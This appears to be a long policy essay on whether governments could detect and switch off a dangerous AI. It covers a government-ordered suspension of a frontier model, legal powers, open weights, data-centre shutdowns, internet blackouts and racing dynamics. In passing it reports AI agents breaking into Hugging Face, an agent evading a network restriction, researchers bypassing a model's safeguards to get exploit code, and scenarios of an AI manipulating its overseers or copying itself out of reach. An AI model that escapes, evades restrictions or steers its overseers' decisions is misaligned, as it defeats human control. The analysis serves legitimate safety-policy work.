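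In a hybrid like this, the party can still stop nearly any company it chooses, but it doesn't direct every company's daily work. An order to halt an AI would reach managers who are used to competing and local officials who may have put public money into the product. They would probably comply with a clear order from the top leaders, but if the order were vague, they would have good reason to look for the interpretation that harmed them least.

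### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

The clearest case of a government stopping a frontier model comes from the United States. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. At 5.21 pm on 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence before any foreigner, including its own foreign staff, could use either model anywhere in the world. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

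The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on the spot, so it went further than the government required and switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computers, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. In David Sacks's account, reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and that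 several weaker models could find them too. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, the company also complained that the letter gave no details of the danger.

The company then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that two weeks of joint work had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests.

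The government was worried that people might use Fable 5 to attack computers, and nobody claimed that the model was acting on its own. The case is still informative as a test of authority, because the company thought the order was wrong but obeyed it within hours. However, the company had very little at stake compared with shutdowns that a government might one day have to order. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that customers could still use the company's other models.

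The order was also much narrower than a "kill switch". It cut off customers and foreign employees, but American staff could presumably have kept running Fable 5 inside the company and training its successor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a few weeks later were in an internal test with no customers, so a similar order would not have stopped them.

### Which American powers could stop an AI

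The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence from then on. According to Just Security, the department fairly regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department had not used one before to control access to an AI model.

The legal difficulty is whether remote use of a model counts as an "export". A customer abroad who types a question to Fable 5 never receives the model, which stays on computers that Anthropic uses. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote use under the law, which suggests members thought the existing law did not cover it. The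 government might have argued that dangerous answers are exports, but Harvard Law Review notes that the letter targeted the models themselves and did not mention individual answers. Rozenshtein, however, finds the legal framework at least plausible.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order cancelled. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, so the courts may never decide whether it had the power to impose them.

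A president has other powers that might apply. The table sets out the main ones.

| Power | What a president could do with it | Use on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls (2018 law) | Require a licence before foreigners use a model | Commerce used it on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on contested legal grounds |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Declare an emergency and block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | No president has stopped a model with it. Judges blocked an attempt to ban the app TikTok under it in 2020 |
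| Defense Production Act (1950) | Put the government's orders first and allocate materials and facilities | The Biden administration used it to make companies report large training runs. Nobody has used it to stop one |
| Communications Act (1934), Section 706 | Close wire communications in a war or under the threat of one | No president has tried |
| Procurement | Stop buying from a company and steer contractors away from it | The Pentagon has done this to Anthropic, which is fighting it in court |

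None of these fits a training run very well. If an American company is training a model with American staff in its own data centre, there is no export and perhaps no foreign interest. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to get things made, so a government lawyer would have to argue that it also lets a president take a company's computers to prevent production. Losing foreign staff would slow a training run, since AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers, but the computers would keep running.

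Procurement is even slower. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth refused in June to change the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to Fortune (2026). The designation costs Anthropic business but doesn't stop anybody else from using Claude.

American officials therefore depend a good deal on companies agreeing to their requests. Companies often do. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. A company that refused could go to court, and a judge might suspend the order during the case. A Chinese company has no comparable way to resist. This difference could matter in an emergency lasting only hours, though the American government could probably get its way for the first few days because executives would be afraid of being wrong.

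### Why a ruler might give the order

A ruler who wants to stay in power has a strong reason to stop an AI that might take it from him. Elon Musk met senior officials in China in 2023. According to Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, Musk told them that if China built a superintelligence, it would run the country instead of the party. The officials apparently took this seriously, and China issued its first rules on generative AI soon afterwards. Musk gave a similar account himself that summer.

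The story is weaker evidence than it sounds. China's cyberspace regulator published a draft of those rules in April 2023, before Musk arrived at the end of May, and they mostly cover what chatbots may say. The two men who gave the account also both wanted governments to worry about superintelligence. But Musk's argument doesn't depend on the story, because a party that won't share power with a billionaire has no reason to share it with a machine.

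The crackdown of 2020 supports the argument better. The Star reports that China's leaders had come to see companies such as Alibaba as a threat to the government because the companies held so much data and were so much a part of daily life. The leaders were prepared to destroy an enormous amount of wealth to deal with it. If they saw an AI the same way, they would probably accept great damage to get rid of it.

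Rulers would first have to see the AI as a threat. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised regulators days before they cancelled its listing. An AI that was becoming dangerous might do nothing to offend officials. It might be doing what they had asked, and doing it very well. Officials who are used to looking for rivals among people could trust such an AI for too long.

Washington was willing to act against Fable 5 on evidence that Anthropic considered trivial. But the administration already disliked the company. Rozenshtein reports that it had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. This suggests that a government's willingness to act depends partly on whose AI it is. A president might immediately stop a company he distrusts but give a friendly one the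 benefit of the doubt for a month. China's leadership could be similarly lenient with a company it regards as a national champion.

### Why a ruler might wait

Rivalry is the most obvious reason for delay. A leader who switches off his country's best AI has to assume that the other side's is still running. He may also be unsure whether the warning is genuine or was planted by the other side to make him stop. Rozenshtein thinks that even the American dispute over a single product put pressure on the government to settle quickly, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American industry.

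Shutting down an AI gets harder every year as more comes to depend on it. After the Fable order, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig told companies to search their sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows for anything that might be calling the model without their knowledge, even though the model was only three days old. If Beijing succeeds in putting AI into every industry, a Chinese leader considering a shutdown in 2030 might find that nobody could tell him what would happen to hospitals, ports and payments. A military would be harder to persuade. If commanders relied on an AI to track incoming missiles, they would resist turning it off during a crisis with another country, which is also when its mistakes would be most dangerous.

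The harm from false alarms is easy to underestimate. Suppose shutting down an AI would cost a country $100 billion and letting it escape would cost $5 trillion. If a shutdown is sure to work, the leader should order one whenever the chance of escape is above 2%, because 2% of $5 trillion is $100 billion. But if he acts on warnings that weak, about 49 out of every 50 shutdowns will be unnecessary. Each time, people will have lost money and perhaps lives, without seeing any disaster prevented. An official who recommended the first two shutdowns might be fired before the third warning.

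Fable 5 is a mild example of this. Anthropic said that if the government applied the same standard to everybody, it "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). The government lifted the controls in under three weeks. It may well have been right to be cautious, but the officials involved will probably want better evidence next time, and they may not get it if the system hides what it is doing.

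### When the advice comes from an AI

A leader deciding whether to shut down an AI will ask for advice, and before long much of that advice will come from AI. Even without any plot, an aide with a hundred thousand pages of logs and one hour to read them will ask a model to summarise them. If the model under suspicion, or a closely related one, writes the summary, the leader is in effect getting advice from the AI that might be shut down.

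The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictatorships are especially vulnerable to an AI that tries to gain power. In the United States, such an AI would have to get past the president, Congress, the courts, state governors and the press, while in a dictatorship it might have to manipulate only one man, who is probably already suspicious of everyone. Harari imagines an AI security system that wakes a leader at night to warn him that his defence minister is about to murder him. The leader must either kill a minister who may be loyal or ignore the warning and risk being murdered. Harari compares this with the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what information reached him.

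One reply is that rulers know this danger better than anybody. Those who last tend to move generals around, keep old friends outside the official hierarchy, and set up several security services that watch each other. Tiberius had Sejanus executed. The ancient historian Josephus writes that Tiberius's sister-in-law had warned him in a letter sent by a messenger she trusted.

Tiberius was lucky to have a source of information that Sejanus did not control. If a modern ruler's rival security services all use the same model, or models that share a flaw, each could give him the same false reassurance. His suspicion could make matters worse, because a machine with no visible family, faction or ambition may look more trustworthy than any general. The reply is fairly convincing for a ruler who keeps some advisers and instruments entirely free of AI, but it gets weaker as doing so becomes less convenient.

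Harari's contrast between the two kinds of government is also smaller when the decision is whether to turn off an AI. Congress and the courts can stop a president from acting, but they have hardly any way to make him turn an AI off in an emergency. The powers in the table belong to the president or to people who work for him. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In such a system, an AI would have to persuade only one person not to turn it off.

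### Pauses that no state ordered

Several of the largest pauses in AI work in 2026 happened without any public government order. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused most work with its most powerful models after an agent in a training run got round a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot.

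A pause therefore does not require a state order. The companies also stopped work that the Commerce Department's letter did not cover, such as training and internal tests. They could do this because they knew which runs were risky, whereas an official would have had to ask them.

But neither company can stop a competitor. Both also paused only after incidents had occurred. A company that was short of money, or that thought a rival was about to overtake it, might have decided differently. Government pressure may also have contributed. After June, every American developer knew that Washington could take a product off the market within hours, and a company that pauses voluntarily can set its own terms.

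On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might have asked good questions about OpenAI's message board in May, but the accord would not have let the auditor or the president stop the test.

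Amodei had asked for more than this in an essay published shortly before the Fable letter. He argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Such a law would matter most if a company disagreed that its model was dangerous. The main American precedent so far is Fable 5, which the company switched off even though it publicly disagreed.

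## Whether the order would reach every copy

Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 within hours because customers used it only on computers that the company ran or rented. A government trying to stop a dangerous AI may have a much harder job, depending on where the copies are and who is running them.

### What there is to switch off

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called its weights. To use the model, someone loads this file into the memory of a computer with suitable chips. One file can start any number of running copies, and a company with millions of customers needs many of them.

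The switch-off argument is right that a running copy stops when its computer loses power. But the file stays on the disk, which doesn't need power to keep it. To get rid of an AI for good, a state has to stop every running copy and also find every stored one, or at least keep people from loading the stored copies again.

Neither the file nor the computer has to be very big. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* gives the size of its smallest version as 626 gigabytes. That fits on a portable hard drive and in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which together hold 1,128 gigabytes. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored as compactly as Ergo, it would take up about 1,600 gigabytes and need two such servers. Few households could afford these servers, but a university department or a medium-sized company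 could buy or rent them.

Evaluations in controlled settings have found that models are getting better at copying themselves to other computers, but real networks have defences and other obstacles that those settings leave out.

### The largest data centres

People who make the switch-off argument are usually thinking of something much bigger than two servers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers in November 2026. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene has about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects about four in five of its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

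Nobody has a complete count of such places. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) identifies more than 350 planned campuses, announced since early 2021, that would each need over 100 megawatts. Companies have not built all of them and may never build some. North America accounts for 80% of the power in plans announced in 2025.

China's sites seem to be much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts. The site uses Huawei's own chips, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates its computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. A Chinese official trying to halt the country's largest training runs would therefore have less to switch off than an American one.

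Sites of this size are easy for a government to find. Epoch locates them using satellite images and building permits. If a dangerous AI existed only in two or three of them, the order to stop it would almost certainly reach every copy. An AI is most likely to be confined to so few sites while it is still in training, since training a frontier system takes an enormous number of chips working together.

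Once training is over, the size of these sites is a much weaker guide to how hard the AI would be to stop. A company needs hundreds of megawatts to serve millions of customers, but a single copy needs only a server or two, and one copy might be enough for a thief or an escaped AI.

### Copies abroad and copies that people depend on

Companies often run a commercial model in several data centres, sometimes in more than one country, so that one breakdown doesn't stop the service. A government with power over the developer can still reach these copies, because the developer can shut them down remotely, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The customers' governments have much less power. Australia, for example, could block its citizens from using a foreign AI, but the AI would keep running abroad.

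The developer also has to know where every copy is. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI at first overlooked one version of the models involved, even though it was on the company's own systems.

If essential services rely on an AI, the state may be unable to stop every copy at once, even if it can reach them all. Each service would need a replacement, such as an older model or staff who still know how to do the work by hand. A minister would probably exempt services without a replacement, and the AI would keep running in those.

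Governments can prepare for this. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, recommend "circuit breakers" in power grids, supply chains and stock markets to keep one failure from spreading to everything else. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI. Circuit breakers also help in ordinary accidents, so a government could justify paying for them even if it dismissed the warnings about AI.

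### Open weights

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer switch the model off. It can stop offering its own service and delete the weights from its website, but it has no control over the copies other people have downloaded. Those people can alter the model, pass it on, and run it where nobody is monitoring them.

The best open models are somewhat behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

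GLM-5.2 was the stronger of the two. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as a closed model from just under seven months earlier.

DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. But on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. The headline figure of four to seven months therefore slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek was.

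Other measures give similar gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, and cites Epoch's figure of four months. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it may favor a small estimate, but its figure is close to the British government's.

If a closed model proved able to escape and survive on its own, and the gap between closed and open models stayed the same, governments would have perhaps half a year before anyone could download a model with similar abilities. That would be enough time to fix some known flaws in important networks, but probably not to build a system for tracking down rogue copies. AISI warns that the gap could change, because two closed models made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026 and open models may not match them as quickly. In a later test by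 AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

An open model can still be under control even though its developer can't recall it, because somebody chose to run each copy and can normally turn it off. The danger is that one copy escapes its user's control, or that a user deliberately sets it loose. Even if the police found that copy, identical ones on thousands of other computers might do the same thing in similar circumstances, and no company could send them all a correction.

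### Why open releases are awkward for the Chinese argument

The switch-off argument relies on the party-state's control over machines and the people who run them. But Chinese companies have been publishing their best models, which lets people run them on machines the party-state doesn't control.

When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, the state news agency Xinhua welcomed the release as a way to bring advanced AI to poorer countries. Its article, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), reported that anyone in the world could now download, run and adapt K3, then the third most capable model on one independent ranking. It also said that people had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times. Many of these must be repeat downloads, since the total exceeds the world's population, and plenty of the files are probably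 unused. But even if only one download in a million led to a copy that was still running abroad, there would be 10,000 such copies.

The article criticises American companies for keeping their models closed, on the grounds that this lets a few companies and countries monopolise the benefits and risks of AI. The complaint about benefits is fair, because a clinic in Laos can use K3 without asking permission from California or Beijing. But anyone relying on a switch-off would want the risks monopolised in this way, because AI systems are much easier to switch off when they are all in one place.

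A defender of the Chinese argument could reply that the models published so far are too weak to escape and survive, and that Beijing would forbid publication before models became strong enough. Beijing could certainly do this, since its companies have obeyed much more expensive orders. But regulators would have to recognise the danger before publication, because open weights, unlike an ordinary product, cannot be recalled. They would have to make that judgement using tests that mostly examine what a model says.

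Beijing also has no say over what foreign companies publish. The French company Mistral released a trillion-parameter open model in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), and Amazon's Ergo is American. Mozilla reports that Washington considered banning open models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. If an open model from any of these countries became dangerous, every government would have to deal with copies it had no part in releasing.

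### Stopping a service and cutting a site's power

The mildest way to stop an AI is to tell the company that runs it to end the service. This does little harm beyond the loss of the service, and the company's engineers can do it in an orderly way. It works as long as the company is willing, or afraid to refuse, and the AI has not got onto anyone else's computers.

If the company can't or won't stop the AI, the state can cut the site's power. Barnett and colleagues consider it technically relatively straightforward to shut down an AI that is confined to data centres. But data centres have batteries and backup generators that keep them running when the grid fails, and someone would have to turn those off too. According to Uptime Intelligence, the companies behind the largest planned AI campuses intend to build their own power stations and not use the grid at all.

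If a data centre has its own power station, officials could shut the station down without cutting power to a nearby city, so they might give the order sooner. But they would have to send people to the site or rely on the owner's staff to obey. China would probably have little difficulty, because it has close control over companies and their managers. In the United States, a governor who wanted to cut off a data centre with its own gas turbines might first have to find out which law allowed it.

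Cutting the power also stops everything else at the site. Epoch notes that a data centre can run many jobs for different users at once. A hospital's records might be on the same computers as the dangerous AI. This harm is local and fairly easy to predict, though, and most governments would accept it if they were confident that no copy had left the site.

### Internet blackouts

If copies might have escaped, a government could cut off internet access for a region or the whole country. After deadly riots in Ürümqi in July 2009, China cut off most of Xinjiang, a region of more than 20 million people, from the wider internet until May 2010. It also blocked text messages and international calls for much of that time.

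The blackout shows what the party-state is willing and able to do. Few governments could have kept it going for ten months, and Beijing did so despite the harm to local businesses. However, residents could still visit some websites hosted inside the region. The authorities were trying to stop people from organising and from contacting the outside world, so they could leave the local network on. An AI already running on a server in Ürümqi could have kept working and used whatever the local network still reached.

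Internet shutdowns are now common. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* lists 313 in 52 countries that year, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Access Now, a digital rights campaign group, defines shutdowns broadly, to include blocks on communication platforms as well as complete disconnection. The United States appeared on the list for the first time, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, and 75 of the shutdowns continued into 2026.

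The estimated cost of internet shutdowns is surprisingly low. Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns*, a website that keeps its own narrower count, put the loss at about $83 million in economic output across all affected countries over twelve months. It counted 96 shutdowns over roughly the same period, so the average cost was under $1 million. Most governments have been switching off places and services that their economies could do without for a while, so this figure is almost no guide to the cost of cutting off Shanghai, where people pay for nearly everything by phone.

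These shutdowns also don't show that a blackout would work against an AI. Internet Society says there is no evidence that they achieve their goals, but those goals are usually to calm protests, stop rumours and prevent cheating in exams. Stopping software from spreading is a different task, and in one respect it is harder. A few leftover connections hardly matter if a government is trying to keep a crowd from gathering, but an AI might need only one to send a copy abroad. Iran cut off nearly the whole country on 8 January 2026, and it reportedly had to target Starlink satellite connections as well, according to TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world’s population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026).

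An internet blackout also leaves computers running. It can keep copies from spreading or working together while officials look for them, and might keep a foreign AI out of a country if no copy is already inside. But officials would also have to search without the internet, which would slow them down.

### Global measures

If an AI had spread around the world, national measures would not be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do by itself at short notice. Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, which often works for the government, looked at three options that might have a global effect: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the whole internet, and AI tools that would fight the rogue AI.

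A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can create damaging voltages in wires and electronics. The pulse is close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, nobody knows how many computers would break. A metal-clad building without windows would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may well be among the better-protected buildings. The power grid is more vulnerable, so people could lose their electricity while some of the AI's computers survived. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and respond with their own weapons.

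Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very hard to do alone. Its designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. Vermeer considers three approaches:

- **Routing:** the large networks that carry traffic between other networks could stop announcing their routes. The United States would have to control nearly all of these networks at once, and most are probably based abroad.
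- **Names:** the 12 organisations that run the main directory of internet names could shut it down. Nine are American, so Vermeer thinks this may be the easiest of the three. But most name lookups would continue for about a day, and an AI could do without names by using numerical addresses.
- **Physical connections:** people could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but some would find another way through.

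None of these would remove the AI from computers it was already on. Vermeer also expects severe harm to finance, traffic control, public safety and the armed forces, all of which depend on the internet.

The third option is to send software after the AI. One kind would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up their capacity, leaving none for the rogue AI. Another would hunt for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, partly because the hunters could have whole data centres to themselves while the rogue AI had to find computers wherever it could. But nobody has built them. To succeed, a hunter might need as much independence as the rogue AI, and people could then lose control of the hunter as well.

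Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and joint planning. This conclusion depends in large part on his assumptions. He assumes the AI can survive without human maintainers and is deeply involved in important systems, and he leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres. An AI like the agents that broke into Hugging Face would be much easier to stop, because those agents depended on computers that OpenAI controlled.

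Vermeer's study also isn't fully independent of Gruetzemacher's response plan, because Gruetzemacher was one of the study's reviewers. Still, the two don't agree on everything. Gruetzemacher's plan calls for governments to cut off an AI's access to power and networks worldwide, and Vermeer's figures show how difficult that would be for any government acting alone.

A state could also ask other states for help, or threaten them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to establish who was responsible before they could decide how to deal with other countries. This could take days, and a government that wrongly blamed a rival would lose the partner it most needed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose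 that states deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. Sabotage might stop a project in a known data centre, but it would do little against copies that nobody could find. Agreements between states would be less dangerous, but governments might not reach them in time.

### What governments would have to build first

Barnett and colleagues list the abilities governments would need to halt dangerous AI work, and rate how ready the technology is for each. "High" means no technical obstacle remains, "medium" means a real system would take significant effort, and "low" means not even a working prototype exists. The table gives some of their ratings.

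| Ability | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking shipments of AI chips | High |
| Inspecting data centres regularly | High |
| Monitoring or restricting what data centres do | High |
| Limiting the publication of high-risk models | High |
| Gathering AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Medium |
| Chips that report their own location | Low |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low |
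| Monitoring or restricting personal computers | Low |

Governments could start on much of this now, but most of the measures that are ready would help only while dangerous models remained in large data centres. Barnett and colleagues think that if such models had already spread, governments might also have to watch or restrict personal computers, and nobody knows how to do that well. They say that tracking down a rogue AI running on many ordinary computers could be "very difficult or effectively impossible", and that it is unclear whether anyone could shut it down.

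The ratings cover technology but not politics. Limiting the publication of high-risk models is rated "high" because a law would be enough, but Washington has just declined to pass one and Beijing's news agency celebrates the releases. MIRI wants a halt, so it has an interest in showing that one is possible if governments start soon. But the ratings do not especially help its case, since most of the plans it examined depend on at least some technology that doesn't exist yet.

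China is well placed to build several of these things. It could register every large data centre and station inspectors in each one without years of lawsuits, and it could tell companies to stop publishing their models' weights. A government that took the switch-off argument seriously would want all of this in place before it needed to switch anything off.

### All four conditions together

The state stops the AI only if the conditions of detection, willingness, authority and reach are all met. Nobody knows the real chances, but suppose for illustration that each condition has a 0.8 chance of being met, independently of the others. The chance that the state stops the AI is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41.

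| Illustrative case | Detection | Willingness | Authority | Reach | Chance of stopping the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Perfect authority | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| Perfect authority, worse detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| Perfect authority, worse detection, better reach | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.46 |

Perfect authority, the condition the Chinese argument is about, raises the chance only to 0.51. If the same centralisation makes people more afraid to report bad news, and detection falls to 0.6, the chance drops to 0.38, leaving the state worse off than when it had less authority.

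Centralisation might also improve reach, for example by keeping every copy in a few guarded places. In the last row, the gain in reach more than offsets the loss of detection, compared with the first row. The two rows would be equal if reach rose only to about 0.85. But with detection at 0.6, even perfect reach would give only 0.48, less than the 0.51 from perfect authority with no loss of detection.

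The conditions are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities can give the wrong answer. The chance of meeting all four could be as high as 0.8, if the state failed at all of them in the same emergencies, or as low as 0.2, if it failed at each one in a different fifth of emergencies.

Reach and willingness are linked partly because both depend on when officials discover the dangerous AI. If they discover it early, its copies are still in one place, but the evidence is weak and the leader may not believe it. If they discover it late, the evidence is overwhelming, but some copies are out of reach. Suppose, again as an illustration, that half of all discoveries come early, with reach at 1.0 and willingness at 0.6, and half come late, with reach at 0.6 and willingness at 1.0. Both still average 0.8, but the chance in the first row falls from 0.41 to 0.38. In this example, catching every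 AI early would raise reach to 1.0 but leave the overall chance at 0.38, unless leaders also became more willing to act on weak evidence.

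## Whether one state-run project would reduce racing

Keeping every copy of a frontier system in a few guarded places would make the system easier to switch off. Central control might also make it less dangerous to begin with. Companies competing to build the most capable AI have a reason to skimp on safety, because one that stops to check its work may lose. A centralised project, which gathers frontier development into one organisation that a state owns or directs, would remove that reason, at least within one country.

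### A model of racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this argument into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

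A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. It doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's victory is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), so the difference is *s* × *e*, and the cut gains the team ε × *s* × *e*/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The cut therefore costs it ε/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

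*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. The paper's separate equations for teams that know more about each other give higher risks for the same μ and *e*.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
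|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% |
| Every team knows every team's | 67% | 83% |

Knowledge of teams' capabilities adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind could lose its lead by being careful. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the first row because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores when they release a model, so the last row is probably more realistic.

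Adding teams usually raises the risk in the model, but not always. If μ is 5, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and with five teams, a weak one seldom wins.

Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. The formula multiplies the two, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 face the same 50% risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. Merging five American companies might therefore do little to reduce the risk if it left one American and one Chinese project whose leaders feared each other far more than the company heads had.

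The equations don't cover a single project, because they assume at least one rival. By the model's logic, a team with no rival would gain nothing from haste and would choose complete safety. But real projects also cut corners for other reasons, such as meeting a deadline or keeping a promise to a president. The model also assumes that a team can guarantee safety if it tries hard enough, and nobody knows whether this is true of superintelligence. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model treats a disaster as equally bad for every team. Nobody can measure enmity or μ, so the percentages show what would raise or lower the chance of disaster, but not how large that chance is.

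### Proposals for one American project

Aschenbrenner (2024), who had worked on safety at OpenAI, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expects the government to nationalise the research to stop other countries from stealing it and to keep private individuals from becoming the most powerful people in the world. He nonetheless calls himself "a big believer in the American private sector" (quoted in Dubach, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*).

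Theft matters for racing because a lead is worth little if a rival can copy the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their models' weights from determined states without government help. But a government can provide that help without owning the companies.

Hadshar and Davidson are more doubtful in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note that compares one project with several. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman oppose a national race altogether. Their title refers to the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb. The month before their paper appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI.

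The table gives the effects each of them expects.

| Effect | Aschenbrenner | Forethought | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
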